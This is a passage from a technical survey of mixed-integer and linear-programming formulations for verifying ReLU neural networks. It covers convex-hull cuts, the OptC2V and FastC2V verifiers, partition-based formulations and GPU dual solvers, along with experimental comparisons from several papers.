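| 0 | 0.45 | 1.125 | {1} | y ≤ 2x₁ + 0.5z |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.75 | {1, 3} | y ≤ 2x₁ + x₃ − 0.5z |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.65 | {1} | none violated |

The average of these two cuts is y ≤ 2x₁ + 0.5x₃, the single inequality from the form without z.

How much a cut helps depends on how unequal the tᵢ are. If they all equal t, then x is a weighted average of the all-low and all-high corners, and the hull contains the point (x, y) with y = M⁺t. This is also the largest y the triangle allows at x, so there is nothing to cut off there, however many inputs the neuron has.

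### From polynomial time to a few rounds

Because separation is fast, the ellipsoid method can solve the whole relaxation without listing its exponentially many constraints. The method keeps an ellipsoid that contains the solutions of the linear program and uses the separation rule to test its centre. If the centre violates a constraint, that constraint determines which half of the ellipsoid to discard. The method then encloses the other half in a new ellipsoid of smaller volume and repeats. The number of steps depends on the number of variables and the size of the coefficients, but not on the number of constraints.

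Tjandraatmadja and colleagues use this to prove that the relaxation with the single-neuron hull at every neuron can be solved in polynomial time if the weights and biases are rational. The same result follows from the extended formulation, which is equally tight and gives a linear program of polynomial size. Separation achieves it without the extended formulation's copies of the inputs.

The ellipsoid method is slow in practice, so verifiers use the simplex method with cuts. The dual simplex method suits the loop because it can start from the previous solution and repair only the violation of the new constraint. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues found it faster than the alternatives, and found that linear programs after the first were generally quicker to solve. But the polynomial guarantee no longer applies, and the number of rounds may be large. Since the bound is valid after every round, implementations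 usually run a few rounds and stop.

### Cuts against copies

Anderson and colleagues compared the two exact forms on MNIST classifiers. For each of 100 random pairs of a test image and a wrong class, they used Gurobi to maximize the wrong class's score minus the right class's score, with a single thread and a 30-minute limit per problem.

The smaller network has 692 ReLU neurons, 676 of them in a convolutional layer, and ε was 0.1. The method with cuts started from the big-M formulation, used the separation rule with z, and ran with Gurobi's general-purpose cuts turned off. In the journal version, Anderson and colleagues added a second network with the same architecture, trained with a penalty on absolute weights. The table gives average times, the remaining gap between the best solution and the proven bound, and the number of problems on which each method was fastest.

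| Method | Ordinary training: time | Gap | Fastest on | Weight penalty: time | Gap | Fastest on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-M with hull cuts | 174 s | 0.53% | 81 | 9 s | 0% | 100 |
| Extended formulation | 890 s | 1.26% | 6 | 1,120 s | 3.00% | 0 |
| Big-M with Gurobi's cuts | 1,233 s | 6.03% | 0 | 435 s | 1.80% | 0 |
| Big-M without cuts | 1,800 s | 125.6% | 0 | 1,646 s | 21.52% | 0 |

On the first network, hull cuts were about seven times faster than big-M with Gurobi's cuts. The true ratio is probably larger, because big-M ran out of time on 79 of the 100 problems and each of those counts as only 1,800 seconds in the average. The extended formulation ran out of time on only 19, so its copies of the inputs helped on a network of this size, but cuts gave the same tightness in about a fifth of the time.

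The weight penalty made the problems much easier for every method except the extended formulation. With cuts, Gurobi solved 69 of them in under 10 seconds and all of them in under two minutes. Anderson and colleagues credit sparsity, but the share of weights equal to zero rose only from 0.3% to 4%. The share of stable neurons rose from 27.8% to 73.1%, leaving about 190 unstable neurons instead of 500, and this seems the likelier cause. Oddly, the extended formulation did not benefit too, even though a stable neuron needs no copies.

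The larger network is the convolutional classifier with 3,604 hidden neurons. Here Anderson and colleagues did not try to solve the problems fully. They compared the bounds before any branching, with ε = 10/256:

| Method | Average bound | Time | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-M without cuts | 302 | 3 s | |
| Big-M with hull cuts | 255 | 8 s | 15% |
| Big-M with Gurobi's cuts, stopped early | 290 | 15 s | 4% |
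| Big-M with Gurobi's cuts | 247 | 613 s | 18% |
| Extended formulation | none | over 1,800 s | |

The extended linear program did not finish on any of the 100 problems. Hull cuts took five seconds longer than plain big-M and achieved most of the improvement that Gurobi's own cuts took ten minutes to reach. Gurobi's cuts gave a slightly better final bound, which is possible because general-purpose cuts can go beyond the single-neuron hull by combining constraints from several neurons.

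This is good evidence about speed but little evidence about verification. Proving robustness requires a bound below 0, and the average of 255 is far above that. The experiment also doesn't show how tight the full hull is on this network, because Gurobi, with its own cuts turned off, called the separation routine only a few times and stopped while violated inequalities remained. The extended formulation would have given the full hull's bound, but it never finished.

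### OptC2V: cuts in a linear program

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on the form without z, OptC2V and FastC2V, where C2V stands for "Cut-to-Verify". Both work through the network layer by layer, bounding each neuron's pre-activation and finally the difference between two class scores.

OptC2V computes each bound with linear programs:

1. Try interval arithmetic first. If it proves that the neuron is stable, move on.
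2. Solve the linear program with the triangle at every earlier unstable neuron.
3. At each of those neurons, sort the inputs and find the most violated inequality. Add it if the violation exceeds 10⁻⁵.
4. Solve again, and repeat step 3 until there have been three rounds of cuts.
5. Keep the better of this bound and the interval bound, discard the cuts, and go on to the next bound.

The triangles stay in the program throughout, with the tightened pre-activation bounds, so OptC2V cannot be looser than the triangle, whereas a hull that uses only the bounds on the inputs can be. Discarding the cuts in step 5 is simple but wasteful, because they depend on a neuron's weights and input box, not on the quantity to maximise, and would remain valid for the next bound.

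Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also tried a mixed-integer program with the corresponding cuts in z. They found the version without on-off variables lighter and more effective, even though it adds every violated inequality.

### FastC2V: cuts without a solver

DeepPoly keeps one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound for each neuron and substitutes them backwards from the output. This backward pass gives a bound on the output but no values for the neurons in between, and separation needs those values. FastC2V recovers them with a forward pass:

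1. Run DeepPoly's backward pass, recording which bound replaced each neuron. The result is a linear function of the inputs, and over a box its maximum is easy to find.
2. Starting from the input that attains the maximum, go forward through the network and set each neuron to the value of the recorded bound.
3. At each unstable neuron, apply the separation rule to these values. If they violate an inequality of the hull, use the most violated one as the neuron's new upper bound.
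4. Repeat the backward pass with the new bounds, and keep the better of the two results.

The paper works through a small network with inputs x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1:

h₁ = max(0, −x₁ + x₂ + 1)

h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + 0.5)

g = max(0, −1.5h₁ + h₂ + 0.5)

output = h₂ + g + 1

With interval bounds, the pre-activations of h₁, h₂ and g lie in [−1, 3], [−0.5, 1.5] and [−4, 2]. DeepPoly first uses the triangle's upper line for g, which is g ≤ −½h₁ + ⅓h₂ + 3/2, and gets

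output ≤ −½h₁ + (4/3)h₂ + 5/2

Now h₁ has a negative coefficient, so its lower bound −x₁ + x₂ + 1 replaces it. The coefficient of h₂ is positive, so its upper bound ¾(1 − x₁) replaces it. This gives

output ≤ 3 − ½x₁ − ½x₂

which is largest at x = (−1, −1), with the value 4.

The forward pass from (−1, −1) gives h₁ = 1, h₂ = 1.5 and g = 1.5. To separate at g, note that h₁ lies between 0 and 3 and has a negative weight, so its high end is 0 and t₁ = (3 − 1)/3 = 2/3. The other input, h₂, is at its maximum, so t₂ = 1. The sorting rule starts with ℓ = 2 and tries h₁ first. Subtracting W₁ = 4.5 would make ℓ negative, so I is empty and h = 1. The inequality is

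g ≤ 2 − ⅔h₁

which allows only 4/3 at h₁ = 1, so g = 1.5 violates it. FastC2V replaces the upper bound for g with this one. The second backward pass then gives

output ≤ 37/12 − (1/12)x₁ − ⅔x₂

with a maximum of 23/6, or about 3.83.

The true maximum is 3, so a large gap remains. But the triangle linear program, with the same interval bounds, cannot give a bound below 4, because the point from the forward pass satisfies every triangle constraint. Exchanging one inequality therefore gets a propagation method past the convex relaxation barrier. In this example, the resulting bound equals the one that the full single-neuron hull gives for the same intervals.

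The exchange can also make the bound worse, because the new inequality is tighter than the triangle at one point but may be looser elsewhere. Step 4 therefore keeps the better result. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues found no benefit from repeating the procedure and suspect that this trade-off is why.

### How many more images they verify

The comparison uses the first 1,000 test images for each of seven networks, excluding those the network misclassifies. 6×100 has five hidden layers of 100 neurons and a final layer of ten, and similar names follow the same pattern. kPoly is a verifier that relaxes small groups of neurons in a layer jointly. The last column counts the images for which a gradient-based attack found no adversarial example, so no sound verifier can verify more images than this.

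| Network | ε | DeepPoly | FastC2V | Triangle program | OptC2V | kPoly | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×100 | 0.026 | 160 | 279 | 201 | 429 | 441 | 842 |
| MNIST 9×100 | 0.026 | 182 | 269 | 223 | 384 | 369 | 820 |
| MNIST 6×200 | 0.015 | 292 | 477 | 344 | 601 | 574 | 901 |
| MNIST 9×200 | 0.015 | 259 | 392 | 307 | 528 | 506 | 911 |
| MNIST small convolutional | 0.12 | 162 | 274 | 242 | 436 | 347 | 746 |
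| MNIST large convolutional | 0.3 | 652 | 691 | 743 | 771 | 736 | 831 |
| CIFAR-10 small convolutional | 2/255 | 359 | 390 | 373 | 398 | 399 | 482 |

FastC2V verified more images than the triangle linear program on six of the seven networks, and was much faster. On 6×100 it took 8.7 seconds per image, compared with 50.5 for the triangle program and 0.7 for DeepPoly. The exception was the large convolutional network, which was trained to be easy to verify. The triangle program was already close to the upper limit on that network, much as in the experiments of Salman and colleagues.

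OptC2V verified more than twice as many images as the triangle program on the 6×100 network, taking 137 seconds per image. According to the paper's text, OptC2V takes 1.2 to 2.7 times as long as the triangle program. But the reported times for the large convolutional network, 102 seconds for OptC2V and 24.9 for the triangle program, differ by a factor of about four.

OptC2V does better than kPoly on five networks and slightly worse on two. The kPoly counts come from an earlier paper, which reported average times between 40 seconds and 8 minutes on different hardware. OptC2V took almost an hour per image on 9×200, though most of that time was spent solving triangle programs at every neuron. The two methods tighten different parts of the relaxation, so Tjandraatmadja and colleagues suggest combining them.

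A conference reviewer of the paper by Tjandraatmadja and colleagues objected that the benchmark has only one trained copy of each network, so the gains might depend on the particular weights. To address this, the published version includes tests on 16 newly trained copies of each of three MNIST architectures. Both methods performed well across the copies and a range of ε.

The tests do not show how much the full hull can verify. On 6×100, OptC2V could not verify 413 of the images that the attack failed to break. More rounds of cuts might verify some of them, others may be impossible to verify with any relaxation of single neurons, and some may have adversarial examples that the attack missed. The networks are also small, with at most about 48,000 neurons, and the solver was Gurobi 8.1 on a CPU. The tests included no modern branch-and-bound verifier, and the dual solvers that compute such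 bounds on graphics processors came later.

### When the cuts do not help

A 2025 test on binarized networks had a much less favourable result. A neuron in a binarized network outputs 1 if its pre-activation is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. Its convex hull also has exponentially many inequalities, two for each subset of its inputs. In *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, Woojin Kim and James Luedtke extended this description to neurons with any bias and tested it as a source of cuts.

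They trained nine MNIST classifiers with two to four hidden layers and chose ten images for each. For every image, they tried several limits on the total change to the pixels and ran Gurobi 10 with a one-hour limit per problem. Before branching, they added the most violated inequality of each kind at every neuron from the second hidden layer on. They repeated this until no violated inequality remained or ten rounds had improved the bound by less than 1%.

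These cuts were compared with inequalities derived from a whole layer. Those inequalities come from small integer programs, each covering one layer, which prove that a neuron is always on or always off for the permitted inputs, or that two neurons cannot be in a certain combination of states. The table shows averages over 445 problems.

| Inequalities added | Time | Problems solved | Branch-and-bound cases |
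|---|---|---|---|
| None | 212 s | 376 | 9,228 |
| Single-neuron hull | 259 s | 370 | 9,501 |
| Neurons fixed on or off | 41 s | 388 | 78 |
| Fixed neurons and pairs | 25.5 s | 431 | 7 |

The hull cuts made the solver slower. They barely tightened the relaxation, so the time spent finding them is not the main reason. On the largest network, the gap between the relaxation's bound and the best known solution averaged 180.2% both with and without the cuts. Given the stopping rule, too few rounds of cuts cannot explain this lack of improvement. Kim and Luedtke checked their code on the problems from an earlier paper by Han and Gómez, where the cuts reduced the gap modestly but again saved no time.

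A possible explanation is that the relaxed solutions have similar values of tᵢ for all the inputs of a neuron. As with ReLUs, the hull then adds nothing to big-M. The study does not test this, and its result may not carry over to ReLU networks, whose neurons do not jump from 0 to 1. The result does show that a tighter description of each neuron can leave the bound for the network almost unchanged, so anyone building a verifier should measure how much the bound improves on their own networks before running more rounds.

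### Cuts during branch and bound

An exact verifier must also decide how often to look for cuts. *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2020) presents one such verifier, based on mixed-integer programming. A hull inequality for the original input box remains valid in every case that the search creates, so the verifier can find cuts once at the start and reuse them. Splitting a neuron can shrink the boxes of later neurons, and looking for cuts again over the smaller boxes gives tighter ones. But these new cuts are valid only within that case, and each one makes the linear program larger.

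Current verifiers also learn cuts from the search itself. According to *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026), α,β-CROWN does this with a method called BICCOS, and the verifier Marabou derives similar cuts in a different way. Suppose the search has proved that no counterexample has all the neurons in a set R₊ on and all those in a set R₋ off. BICCOS then adds

Σ(i∈R₊) zᵢ − Σ(i∈R₋) zᵢ ≤ |R₊| − 1

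where |R₊| is the number of neurons in R₊. If the search rules out neuron 1 being on while neuron 2 is off, for example, the cut is z₁ ≤ z₂. Any other case that violates the cut is settled without further splitting. Unlike a hull inequality, such a cut may exclude inputs that the network can receive, but only inputs that the search has already shown to be harmless. It also links the states of several neurons, which no inequality of a single-neuron hull can do.

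## Grouping inputs to get a formulation of intermediate size

The big-M formulation adds up all of a neuron's weighted inputs and relaxes the total. The extended formulation splits every input into an off share and an on share. *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues, 2021) introduces a range of formulations between these two. They divide the n inputs into N groups, add up the weighted inputs within each group, and split only the N sums.

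Write s_g for the sum of wᵢxᵢ over the inputs in group g, and let A_g and B_g be known lower and upper bounds on it. Each group gets one auxiliary variable v_g, the on share of s_g. The off share is whatever remains, s_g − v_g. The constraints have the same shape as before, with sums in place of inputs:

y = v₁ + … + v_N + bz

y ≥ f(x)

y ≥ 0

A_g·z ≤ v_g ≤ B_g·z, for each group g

A_g(1 − z) ≤ s_g − v_g ≤ B_g(1 − z), for each group g

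L ≤ x ≤ U, with z equal to 0 or 1

When z = 0, the fourth line forces every v_g to 0, so y = 0 and, by the second line, f(x) ≤ 0. When z = 1, the fifth line forces v_g = s_g, so y = f(x). The model is therefore exact for any grouping, and the choice of groups affects only the relaxation. (Anyone comparing this with the paper should know that its on-off variable equals 1 for "off" in this formulation but 1 for "on" in its big-M and projected ones.)

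With N groups, each neuron needs N auxiliary variables and 4N + 2 inequalities, however many inputs it has. One network needs 984 continuous variables under big-M, 1,784 with four groups per neuron, and 89,384 under the extended formulation.

### From big-M to the hull

With one group (N = 1), the first line gives v₁ = y − bz. Substituting this into v₁ ≤ B₁z gives y ≤ M⁺z, and substituting it into the lower bound on s₁ − v₁ gives y ≤ f(x) − M⁻(1 − z). The other two bounds follow from y ≥ 0 and y ≥ f(x), so this is the big-M formulation.

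With one input per group (N = n), each vᵢ is wᵢ times the part of input i assigned to the neuron's on state. Dividing each vᵢ by wᵢ recovers the multiple-choice formulation, so the grouped formulation gives the convex hull of the single neuron.

For any N in between, Fourier–Motzkin elimination removes the v_g just as it removed the copies of the inputs. It leaves 2^N upper bounds on y, one for every set G of groups:

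y ≤ Σ(g∈G) (s_g − A_g(1 − z)) + Σ(g∉G) B_g·z + bz

If A_g and B_g come from interval arithmetic, the grouped formulation's inequalities are the members of the exact hull's exponential family whose set I contains all or none of each group. The grouped formulation takes the smaller of two terms for each group, rather than for each input as the exact hull does. Tsay and colleagues prove that merging two groups makes the relaxation strictly looser, because it removes the inequalities that treated the two groups differently, each of which was facet-defining.

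The neuron with w = (2, 1, 1) and b = −1.5 on the unit box has few enough inputs that we can try every grouping of them. At x = (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) its true output is 0.3.

| Groups | Largest y the relaxation allows |
|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} (big-M) | 1.125 |
| {1, 2} and {3} | 1.083 |
| {1, 3} and {2} | 0.75 |
| {1} and {2, 3} | 0.75 |
| {1}, {2} and {3} (hull) | 0.65 |

Two groups close most of the gap to the hull or almost none of it, depending on which inputs share a group.

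The idea also applies beyond neurons. Kronqvist, Misener and Tsay first published it in *Between steps* (2021), as a general scheme for choices between convex constraints that are sums of one function per variable. Their full-length version, *P-split formulations* (2022), covers any number of alternatives with several constraints each. They prove that one group is always equivalent to big-M, and that splitting a group never loosens the relaxation if the bounds on the parts add up to the bounds on the whole group, as they do over a box. The sequence of formulations ends at the convex hull if the constraints are linear, but usually stops short of it if they are nonlinear. For a choice between two alternatives, the general scheme can need six auxiliary variables per group, but a neuron needs only one because its off and on states restrict the same sums. A plugin for Pyomo, a Python package for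 optimisation models, implements the scheme for the simplest case.

### Which inputs to put together

Tsay and colleagues discuss the choice of groups on a neuron with weights (1, 1, 100, 100) and inputs between 0 and 1. Every grouping includes the two big-M bounds:

y ≤ (b + 202)z

y ≤ x₁ + x₂ + 100x₃ + 100x₄ + bz

Putting the small weights together and the large weights together, as {1, 2} and {3, 4}, adds

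y ≤ x₁ + x₂ + (b + 200)z

y ≤ 100x₃ + 100x₄ + (b + 2)z

Mixing them, as {1, 3} and {2, 4}, adds

y ≤ x₁ + 100x₃ + (b + 101)z

y ≤ x₂ + 100x₄ + (b + 101)z

The paper prints these two pairs in the opposite order from the groupings it names, so a reader who copies them will draw the wrong conclusion. It also leaves b open. Taking b = −101 makes the pre-activation range from −101 to 101 and allows a comparison in numbers:

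| Input x | True output | Big-M | {1, 2} and {3, 4} | {1, 3} and {2, 4} | Hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 50 | 49.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 51 | 50.5 | 51 | 50.5 |

Neither grouping is tighter everywhere, but the mixed one can be tighter by a much larger margin. The sum x₁ + 100x₃ is nearly 100x₃, so the mixed groups come close to treating inputs 3 and 4 individually, and neglecting inputs 1 and 2 loses little tightness. The other grouping can never improve on big-M by more than 2, because its first group contributes at most 2.

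And yet Tsay and colleagues recommend the opposite for real networks, which is to group inputs with similar weights. Their argument is that a neuron with hundreds of inputs and a handful of groups has more important inputs than groups. Mixing then no longer isolates the important ones. It only means that each group neglects its small weights. They propose two rules:

- **Equal size.** Sort the weights from most negative to most positive and cut the list into N stretches with the same number of inputs.
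- **Equal range.** Cut the range of weight values instead. The outermost groups take the lowest and highest 5% of the weights, and the others cover intervals of equal length in between. This needs at least three groups.

The comparison also included random groups and a rule that distributes the sorted weights across the groups so that each group gets a mixture of small and large weights.

The separation rule for the hull suggests another reason to sort the inputs by signed weight. A group's position between its bounds, t_g = (s_g − A_g)/(B_g − A_g), is a weighted average of its inputs' positions tᵢ. If all the t_g are equal, the grouped formulation allows exactly the same y as big-M. Random groups of many inputs tend to have similar t_g because they average over similar mixtures, whereas sorting tends to spread the t_g out. For example, with two groups and weights spread evenly around zero,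 one group contains the negative weights and the other the positive ones. When the inputs are generally high, the first group has a low t_g and the second a high one.

### Bounds on a group

The bounds A_g and B_g can come from interval arithmetic or from linear programs that minimise and maximise s_g over the relaxation of the earlier layers, as in ordinary bound tightening. The second method takes 2N linear programs per neuron, or 4N if the off and on states get separate bounds.

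Here, a group adds a bound on a sum of inputs, which the input box can't express. For the earlier pair of neurons y₁ = max(0, x) and y₂ = max(0, −x), with x between −1 and 1, each output lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic bounds y₁ + y₂ by 2. Their triangle relaxations give y₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and y₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2, and adding these gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, which is exact. If a later neuron takes both as inputs with the same weight, putting them in one group makes B_g half of what the box implies, while putting them in separate groups loses the correlation between them.

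If the group bounds are tightened, a formulation with few groups can exclude points that the exact hull over the input box allows. The weights matter again, because a bound on x₁ + 100x₃ barely restricts x₁, while a bound on x₁ + x₂ restricts both inputs equally.

In their experiments, Tsay and colleagues also bounded the total of all the groups, since this helped every formulation. They therefore needed six linear programs per neuron for two groups and ten for four. They limited each program to five seconds and used the interval bound if it did not finish.

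### Fewer cases, slower cases

A tighter relaxation lets branch and bound discard more cases, but extra variables make each case slower to solve. Kronqvist and colleagues measured both effects on MNIST classifiers with two equal hidden layers. Each problem was to find the image that maximises a given digit's score, with a limit on the image's total brightness. They trained five networks of each size, gave Gurobi half an hour per problem, and averaged over the problems that every formulation solved. The table shows the smaller networks with the tighter brightness limit and the larger networks with the looser one.

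| Groups per neuron | 2 layers of 50: time | Cases | 2 layers of 75: time | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (big-M) | 21 s | 402,000 | 176 s | 1,355,000 |
| 2 | 21 s | 330,000 | 131 s | 777,000 |
| 4 | 26 s | 323,000 | 124 s | 460,000 |
| 8 | 33 s | 226,000 | 172 s | 358,000 |
| 16 | 77 s | 204,000 | 398 s | 328,000 |
| 32 | 166 s | 194,000 | 838 s | 327,000 |
| 50 | 336 s | 141,000 | 1,109 s | 315,000 |

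On the larger networks, going from one group to four achieves 86% of the reduction in cases that fifty groups achieve. Beyond four groups, the number of cases hardly falls, while the time per case keeps rising, to about 27 times that of big-M. The table omits the full hull because Gurobi needed more than five minutes to get past the first case even on the smallest networks.

Grouping helped less on neural networks than on some other problems. On one set of clustering problems, the big-M formulation timed out and the convex hull formulation took 61 seconds on average, while every grouping took between 4 and 13 seconds. Kronqvist and colleagues attribute the smaller benefit on neural networks partly to their layered structure. Bounds in the second layer are loose, so even exact hulls of its neurons give a weak relaxation of the network.

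### Two groups or four

Tsay and colleagues tested the neuron version on three tasks, using Gurobi 9.1 with a limit of one hour per problem. The first, the optimal adversary problem, is to find the largest possible difference between a wrong class's score and the right one's when the total change to the pixels is limited. They used the first 100 test images, with a random wrong class for each. The second task is verification, with a limit on the change to each pixel. The solver can stop once it has determined whether the difference can be positive, which allows larger networks. The third task is to find the smallest total change that produces a given wrong class.

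The table shows the number of problems solved and, in brackets, the average time on the problems that all three formulations solved. The groups are of equal size. The small convolutional network has half as many channels as the large one. On MNIST, the large network has the same layer sizes as the 3,604-neuron classifier.

| Task and network | Limit on the change | Big-M | Two groups | Four groups |
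|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary, MNIST, 2 layers of 100 | 2.5 | 92 (525 s) | 100 (285 s) | 94 (554 s) |
| Adversary, MNIST, 2 layers of 100 | 5 | 38 (1,587 s) | 59 (588 s) | 48 (1,085 s) |
| Adversary, CIFAR-10, 2 layers of 100 | 5 | 62 (1,982 s) | 69 (1,083 s) | 85 (753 s) |
| Verification, MNIST, small convolutional | 0.075 | 30 (633 s) | 52 (140 s) | 42 (282 s) |
| Verification, MNIST, large convolutional | 0.075 | 21 (667 s) | 36 (161 s) | 31 (306 s) |
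| Verification, CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 0.007 | 80 (301 s) | 95 (85 s) | 68 (929 s) |
| Verification, CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 0.010 | 40 (744 s) | 72 (176 s) | 35 (1,041 s) |
| Smallest change, MNIST, 2 layers of 50 | none | 52 (675 s) | 93 (151 s) | 89 (167 s) |

Two groups did at least as well as big-M in all of the paper's main comparisons. Over all eight verification settings, big-M solved 451 problems, two groups 552 and four groups 470. Four groups were best on the dense CIFAR-10 network but did worse than big-M on the large convolutional one, so the best N depends on the problem. Tsay and colleagues' explanation is that easy problems need few cases and benefit most from small linear programs, while harder ones benefit more from a tighter relaxation. On the dense CIFAR-10 network, performance declined again from about seven groups onward.

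The reported times make the grouped formulations look somewhat better than they are. All the verification runs used tightened bounds, and the averages almost certainly leave out the time for computing them. With two groups, verification took 26 seconds on average on the small convolutional CIFAR-10 network, but tightening the bounds for its 2,476 neurons would need nearly 15,000 linear programs, three times as many as big-M needs. The verification runs also turned off Gurobi's own cuts for the grouped formulations but left them on for big-M. Turning them off for big-M helped on some problems and hurt on others.

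The choice of groups matters as much as their number. On the dense MNIST network, formulations grouped by either sorting rule solved more problems than those with random or deliberately mixed groups, which performed worse as N increased. With tightened bounds, big-M outperformed the badly grouped formulations.

### The same relaxation written two ways

A grouped formulation with N auxiliary variables has an equivalent with 2^N inequalities, so the two forms can be compared at equal tightness. Tsay and colleagues made this comparison on the dense MNIST network with a limit of 5, where big-M solves 38 of 100 problems.

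| Groups | Solved with N auxiliary variables | Solved with 2^N inequalities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59 | 41 |
| 5 | 45 | 7 |
| 10 | 31 | 0 |
| 20 | 22 | model too large to build |

The result for five groups is surprising because the form without auxiliary variables has only 2⁵ = 32 exponential-family inequalities, compared with 22 inequalities in the other form. The likely reason is that its constraints are denser. Each input appears in 17 inequalities (half of the 32, plus y ≥ f(x)), but in only three when auxiliary variables are used. With two groups, each input appears three times in both forms, so density can't explain why one solved 59 problems and the other 41.

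A solver can add hull inequalities as cuts instead of starting with all 2^N, so big-M with cuts is a fairer comparison for the grouped formulation. In one test, Tsay and colleagues had Gurobi add the most violated cut for each neuron at regular intervals during the search. Cuts helped big-M at some frequencies, but the formulation with two or more groups outperformed it even at the best frequency. They also report that Botoeva and colleagues had found it best to look for cuts in fewer than 0.025% of cases.

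Second, they added one cut per neuron before the search began. On the dense MNIST network, this raised the number of problems big-M solved from 38 to 51, fewer than the 59 that the two-group formulation solved without cuts. On the small convolutional network, with a limit of 0.25, it raised the number from 68 to 91, more than the 87 that the best grouped formulation solved. This case is an exception to the paper's statement that its formulations "consistently perform best". In verification, the cuts never helped big-M, and the total it solved fell from 451 to 405.

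These results are much less favourable to cuts than those of Anderson and colleagues, where hull cuts made Gurobi about seven times faster. The experiments differ in the networks, solver version, number of threads and way of adding cuts, so they don't show which approach is better in general. Grouping has the practical advantage of needing no code that runs inside the solver.

### What modellers use now

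Five years later, most people who put ReLU networks into mixed-integer programs still use big-M. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer and colleagues, 2026) calls it the most popular approach in the literature, and *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* calls it the most widely used. Even Tsay, who was first author on the grouped formulation, has gone back to big-M. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Tsay, 2026) cites the alternatives as interesting but says that big-M "remains popular given its simplicity".

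Other papers give further reasons. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) notes that all exact encodings have the same optimal solution and differ only in speed, so a paper that isn't about encodings can use the simplest one. Huchette and colleagues note that many specialised techniques for piecewise linear functions work only in low dimensions or for functions that separate into one-variable parts. A neuron with hundreds of inputs meets neither condition, so only general-purpose methods remain. Plate and colleagues mention older work on sewage overflow, also modelled with max(0, ·), in which tailored algorithms could beat mixed-integer models. In the sewage problem, the objective always pushes the overflow towards 0, whereas in a network it can push a neuron's output up or down.

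These are reasons of convenience and generality, not measurements showing that big-M is faster. Splitting the inputs into two groups adds two variables and six inequalities to each neuron, which is not much work for the gains in the verification table.

Newer tight formulations are scarce. In their review of the field, Plate and colleagues name the work of Anderson and colleagues and of Tsay and colleagues for ReLU neurons, both more than five years old, and one recent paper on piecewise linear functions. That paper, *Tightening the mixed integer linear formulation for the piecewise linear approximation* (Ploussard, Li and Pavičević, 2025), addresses a different problem, which is fitting a piecewise linear function to data points. The function is written as the difference of two convex ones, whose slopes the solver must find. Ploussard and colleagues prove that there is always a best fit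 in which each piece passes through enough points to determine it. This lets them fix some variables and shrink the big-M constants, which makes the solver up to 20 times faster than with earlier methods. But their method produces a new function and does not tighten the encoding of an already trained network.

Recent work changes the network instead. Tsay trains with a penalty on the width of the pre-activation intervals. On two test functions, this left 32 to 43 of the 75 neurons unstable in networks with three hidden layers, and Gurobi solved most of the problems in under a second. Without the penalty, Gurobi failed to solve the problems for the deepest networks in half an hour. Test error with the penalty was between 0.9 and 1.75 times that of ordinary training, depending on depth.

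Tsay also directly penalizes the gap between the network's output and its linear relaxation at the training points. Used alone, this penalty nearly eliminated the gap but did not reduce the number of unstable neurons, so Gurobi still had to branch. A tight relaxation alone may therefore not be enough to make the search short.

Other methods work on a trained network or replace its architecture:

- *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* reports speedups of one to four orders of magnitude from removing small weights or whole neurons, in a study of more than 1,000 networks. It also proves that setting weights to zero never widens the bounds from interval arithmetic.
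- Plate and colleagues shift the biases of neurons that are almost always on or off until they are stable, and merge neurons that switch together. In a planning problem for aviation fuel with 14 scenarios, this cut solving time by 40 to 50%, though it made the problem infeasible in two instances.
- Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira (2026), in *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation*, use networks whose output is a convex function of the input. In a food-aid problem, Gurobi solved one such model in 0.12 seconds, while the widest ordinary networks ran into the one-hour limit.

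All of this suits engineers who train a network to approximate a slow simulation and can accept a slightly different network. A verifier, however, has to prove properties of the network it is given, not of a pruned or merged version.

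## Solving the tight relaxation on graphics processors

After every round of cuts, a solver such as Gurobi has to solve another linear program, and branch and bound may need thousands of bounds. Graphics processors (GPUs) can do far more arithmetic per second than CPUs when the work consists of the same simple operations on large arrays, as it does when running a neural network. The simplex method is poorly suited to GPUs because each step depends on the one before, so De Palma and colleagues replaced it with two algorithms that need little more than forward and backward passes through the network.

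### One multiplier for each inequality

Both algorithms use Lagrangian duality, which replaces an inequality y ≤ r with the term β(r − y) in the objective, where β ≥ 0 is the inequality's multiplier. The slack r − y is non-negative wherever the inequality holds, so every β ≥ 0 gives a valid upper bound.

De Palma and colleagues do this with every constraint except the interval bounds on each variable. This leaves a linear function over a box, which is easy to maximise by setting each variable to the upper end of its interval if its coefficient is positive and to the lower end if it is negative.

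The running example has f(x) = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 on the unit square, and the network's output is again y − 0.5x₂. In the formulation with z, the hull has four upper bounds on y, one for each set I of inputs, so there are four multipliers. The table shows the remaining objective for some choices of the multipliers, and its maximum when y lies between 0 and 0.5 and the other variables lie between 0 and 1.

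| β for I empty | β for {1} | β for {2} | β for {1, 2} | Objective | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y − 0.5x₂ | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25x₁ − 0.25x₂ | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2y − 0.1x₂ | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The value 0.25 is again the triangle bound, the best that the two big-M inequalities can give, and 0 is the bound from the single-neuron hull.

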